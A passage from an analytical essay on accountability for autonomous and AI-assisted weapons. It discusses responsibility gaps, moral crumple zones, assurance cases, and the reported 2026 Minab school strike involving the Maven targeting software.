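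The situation in which a system makes a decision can matter as much as the system itself. Spayne and colleagues imagine a warship's AI that detects a fire near a leaking fuel valve, seals the compartment with engineers inside, and removes the oxygen to save the ship. They note that such a decision may have to be justified in court. An investigator would have to recover the maintenance entry about the leak, the crew's positions and the ship's task at the time, because any of these might have changed the decision.

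Four cameras, each recording at ten megabits per second, produce about 108 gigabytes of footage in a six-hour night. A force could save space by keeping only the minutes around each alarm, but it would lose the cases in which the software detected nothing. According to CBS News, the drone that hit Port Shuaiba went undetected, so a record triggered by alarms would not have included it.

### The argument about responsibility gaps

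The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues in *Killer Robots* (2007) that nobody could fairly answer for some acts of a highly autonomous weapon. He imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers aren't responsible if they warned that the aircraft would make its own choices. The commander can't fairly answer for choices she couldn't predict or control. Punishing the machine makes no sense, because it can't suffer. Sparrow thinks a just war requires somebody to be responsible for the deaths in it, and concludes that using such a weapon is unethical.

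Sparrow's point about the commander depends partly on what evidence she has. If she knows that the battery will fire at a crewed aircraft no more than once in 10,000 nights, she knows the risk of switching it on and can fairly answer for whether taking it was reasonable. Blaming her for the result is much less fair if nobody can estimate the rate, because she then can't judge the risk. Better assurance therefore narrows the responsibility gap he describes, at least for a machine as limited as the battery. It would help less with his aircraft, which chooses its own reasons for attacking.

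In *Mind the Gaps* (2020), Burton, Habli and colleagues describe a "semantic gap" between what people want a system to do and what engineers can fully specify. This can lead to a responsibility gap and a liability gap, in which the normal conditions for blaming anyone and for compensating victims, respectively, are missing. Suppose nobody decided how the battery should treat gliders, the training images contained none, and the battery shoots one down. No engineer chose that behaviour, no official accepted the risk, and the pilot's family can't easily show that anyone breached a duty. An assurance case could have exposed the missing decision in time for someone to make it.

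The usual reply is that commanders and states remain responsible whatever the machine does. Corn (2016), in *Autonomous weapons systems*, supports this claim for commanders by comparing autonomous weapons to soldiers. Soldiers are autonomous too, and no training guarantees that they will obey the law of war. Armies may still send them to fight because training and responsible command give enough confidence that they will. Corn would field an autonomous weapon only when its developers can show that it merits similar or greater confidence.

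Corn also contrasts the landmine with Phalanx, a gun that automatically shoots at missiles approaching a ship. Neither can tell a soldier from a civilian, but almost anything that flies low and fast at a warship is attacking it. Confidence in Phalanx comes from where people use it, so whoever chose the place can answer for that choice. The comparison with soldiers is weaker on accountability, because an autonomous weapon that kills a prisoner can't stand trial for murder as a soldier can.

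State responsibility covers some of what remains. Under Additional Protocol I, a state answers for all acts of the people in its armed forces, and it can pay compensation without finding anyone guilty. After the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an American court dismissed the families' claims against the government and the makers of the ship's combat system. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the families $61.8 million without admitting legal liability. Such payments help the bereaved, but they don't identify which person or decision failed, and the force needs to know that before it uses the system again.

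Another risk is that the wrong person answers for the outcome. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who absorbs the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. One of her examples in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel went out when the system signaled a valve to close, but the valve had stuck open. Early accounts blamed the operators for misreading the situation. The informal investigation of the battery's accident goes wrong in the same way.

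A written assurance case can also create a moral crumple zone, in which the operator takes the blame for failures they had little control over. When engineers can't remove a hazard, the easiest response is to add an instruction telling the operator to watch for it. As these instructions accumulate, the operator becomes formally at fault in almost any accident. Reviewers can prevent this by treating each instruction as a claim and asking for evidence that a tired crew can carry it out.

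### What is known about the Minab strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American attack on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Iranian state media, cited by KEYT, a Californian broadcaster, put the death toll at 168 children and 14 adults. The Pentagon hasn't published its investigation, so most of what is known about it comes from officials who spoke anonymously.

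Those officials describe a series of failures. The school's site had once been part of a military compound, and the main intelligence database still listed it as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Satellite images show that walls and separate entrances had divided the school from the base by about 2017. An analyst noted changes in 2019, but in a system that wasn't connected to the database. Before the war, the administration's demand for an overwhelming first strike shortened the time for finalising targets. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also cut most of the staff who worked on preventing civilian harm, leaving Central Command's team with one person instead of ten. None of these specialists reviewed the site. Such reviews had become routine but weren't mandatory, and nobody can say whether one would have caught the error.

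Staff entered the site into Maven, Palantir's targeting software, under its old classification, and the site became a recommended target for the first day. Target-list work that had once taken hours took several minutes. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* points out that the available reporting doesn't establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that investigators were examining whether any AI models were to blame. It said that Anthropic's Claude works with Maven to identify points of interest but doesn't directly create targets. The Pentagon has published no finding on whether an AI system independently decided to attack the school or whether any AI models were to blame.

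In the failure most relevant to assurance, some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, according to the Los Angeles Times, though it isn't clear why. Palantir says that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts said that the government has primary responsibility for data quality, but that users often form their own understanding of what such tools do. If these accounts are right, staff relied on informal confidence in a safeguard that no one had promised them, and each side can now say that the other was responsible for checking the data.

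A written case for using Maven to prepare targets would have needed a claim such as "somebody has compared every target's classification with recent images". Anyone checking this claim would have found either a named person who did the comparison or that nobody had done it. A commander in a hurry could still have accepted the risk, and the school might still have been hit, but investigators would then know who had accepted it. After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A source says these functions have already caught some anomalies. The functions need testing before anyone relies on them, or staff may trust them for the same reasons as before.

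A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that American forces had not taken every practicable step to check what the building was before attacking it, and that this "went beyond negligence", the Los Angeles Times reports. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The mission's report isn't binding, and a finding about a state doesn't establish which individual, if any, is guilty of a crime.

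### Does documentation improve accountability?

The two investigations of the battery's accident suggest that the basis of assurance affects who answers for an outcome, because only the written case contained claims that investigators could test and the names attached to those claims. But the example is invented, and no study appears to have compared real accidents with and without such a case. The Nimrod's safety case is some evidence that even a very bad written case helps investigators after an accident, because the signatures on it helped Haddon-Cave establish who had failed to read what.

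Paperwork can also protect the people who sign it. An official who followed every step can attribute the approval to the process, and the more people sign, the less each of them feels obliged to read. A signature is more useful if the signatory explains in her own words which evidence persuaded her and which doubt worried her most, which is hard to do without reading the report. Under the counter-drone memorandum, only officials who refuse a request must currently provide a signed explanation, so investigators may find the least documentation for the approvals that went wrong.

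The prospect of blame may also discourage people from writing down doubts. Suppose an engineer suspects that the classifier relies on transponder replies. If she only mentions this in conversation, her manager can later deny having known. Recording it as a defeater would force him to pay for 60 more flights or leave a written warning unanswered, and he may let her know that he would have preferred to hear it informally. A rule that punishes only actual knowledge makes this worse, because managers then benefit from not asking. A "should have known" standard is better here because managers can't escape blame by avoiding warnings.

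Armed forces can reduce witnesses' fear of speaking openly by separating safety investigations from discipline. The US Air Force usually investigates a serious accident twice. A safety board can promise witnesses that nobody will use their statements to discipline them, and a separate board produces the account that families and courts can use. The drawback is that the frankest testimony stays private, and relatives may reasonably suspect that it contains what they most want to know.

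Secrecy is the hardest problem for outsiders, who can't use an assurance case to hold anyone to account if they aren't allowed to read it. Some secrecy is legitimate, because a list of the conditions in which the battery fails would be very useful to an enemy. But a force could publish who accepted a risk, when, and whether the system was within its approved limits, without revealing how to defeat it.

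The Minab report remained unreleased even though officials said that it had been all but complete for several months. In October 2026, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers intended to hold it until after the elections at the earliest, while the Pentagon said that the investigation was continuing. KEYT quotes an official who instead attributed the delay to failures that went back years and involved several layers. A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the armed services committee within 30 days of its completion, but the Pentagon decides when the report is complete.
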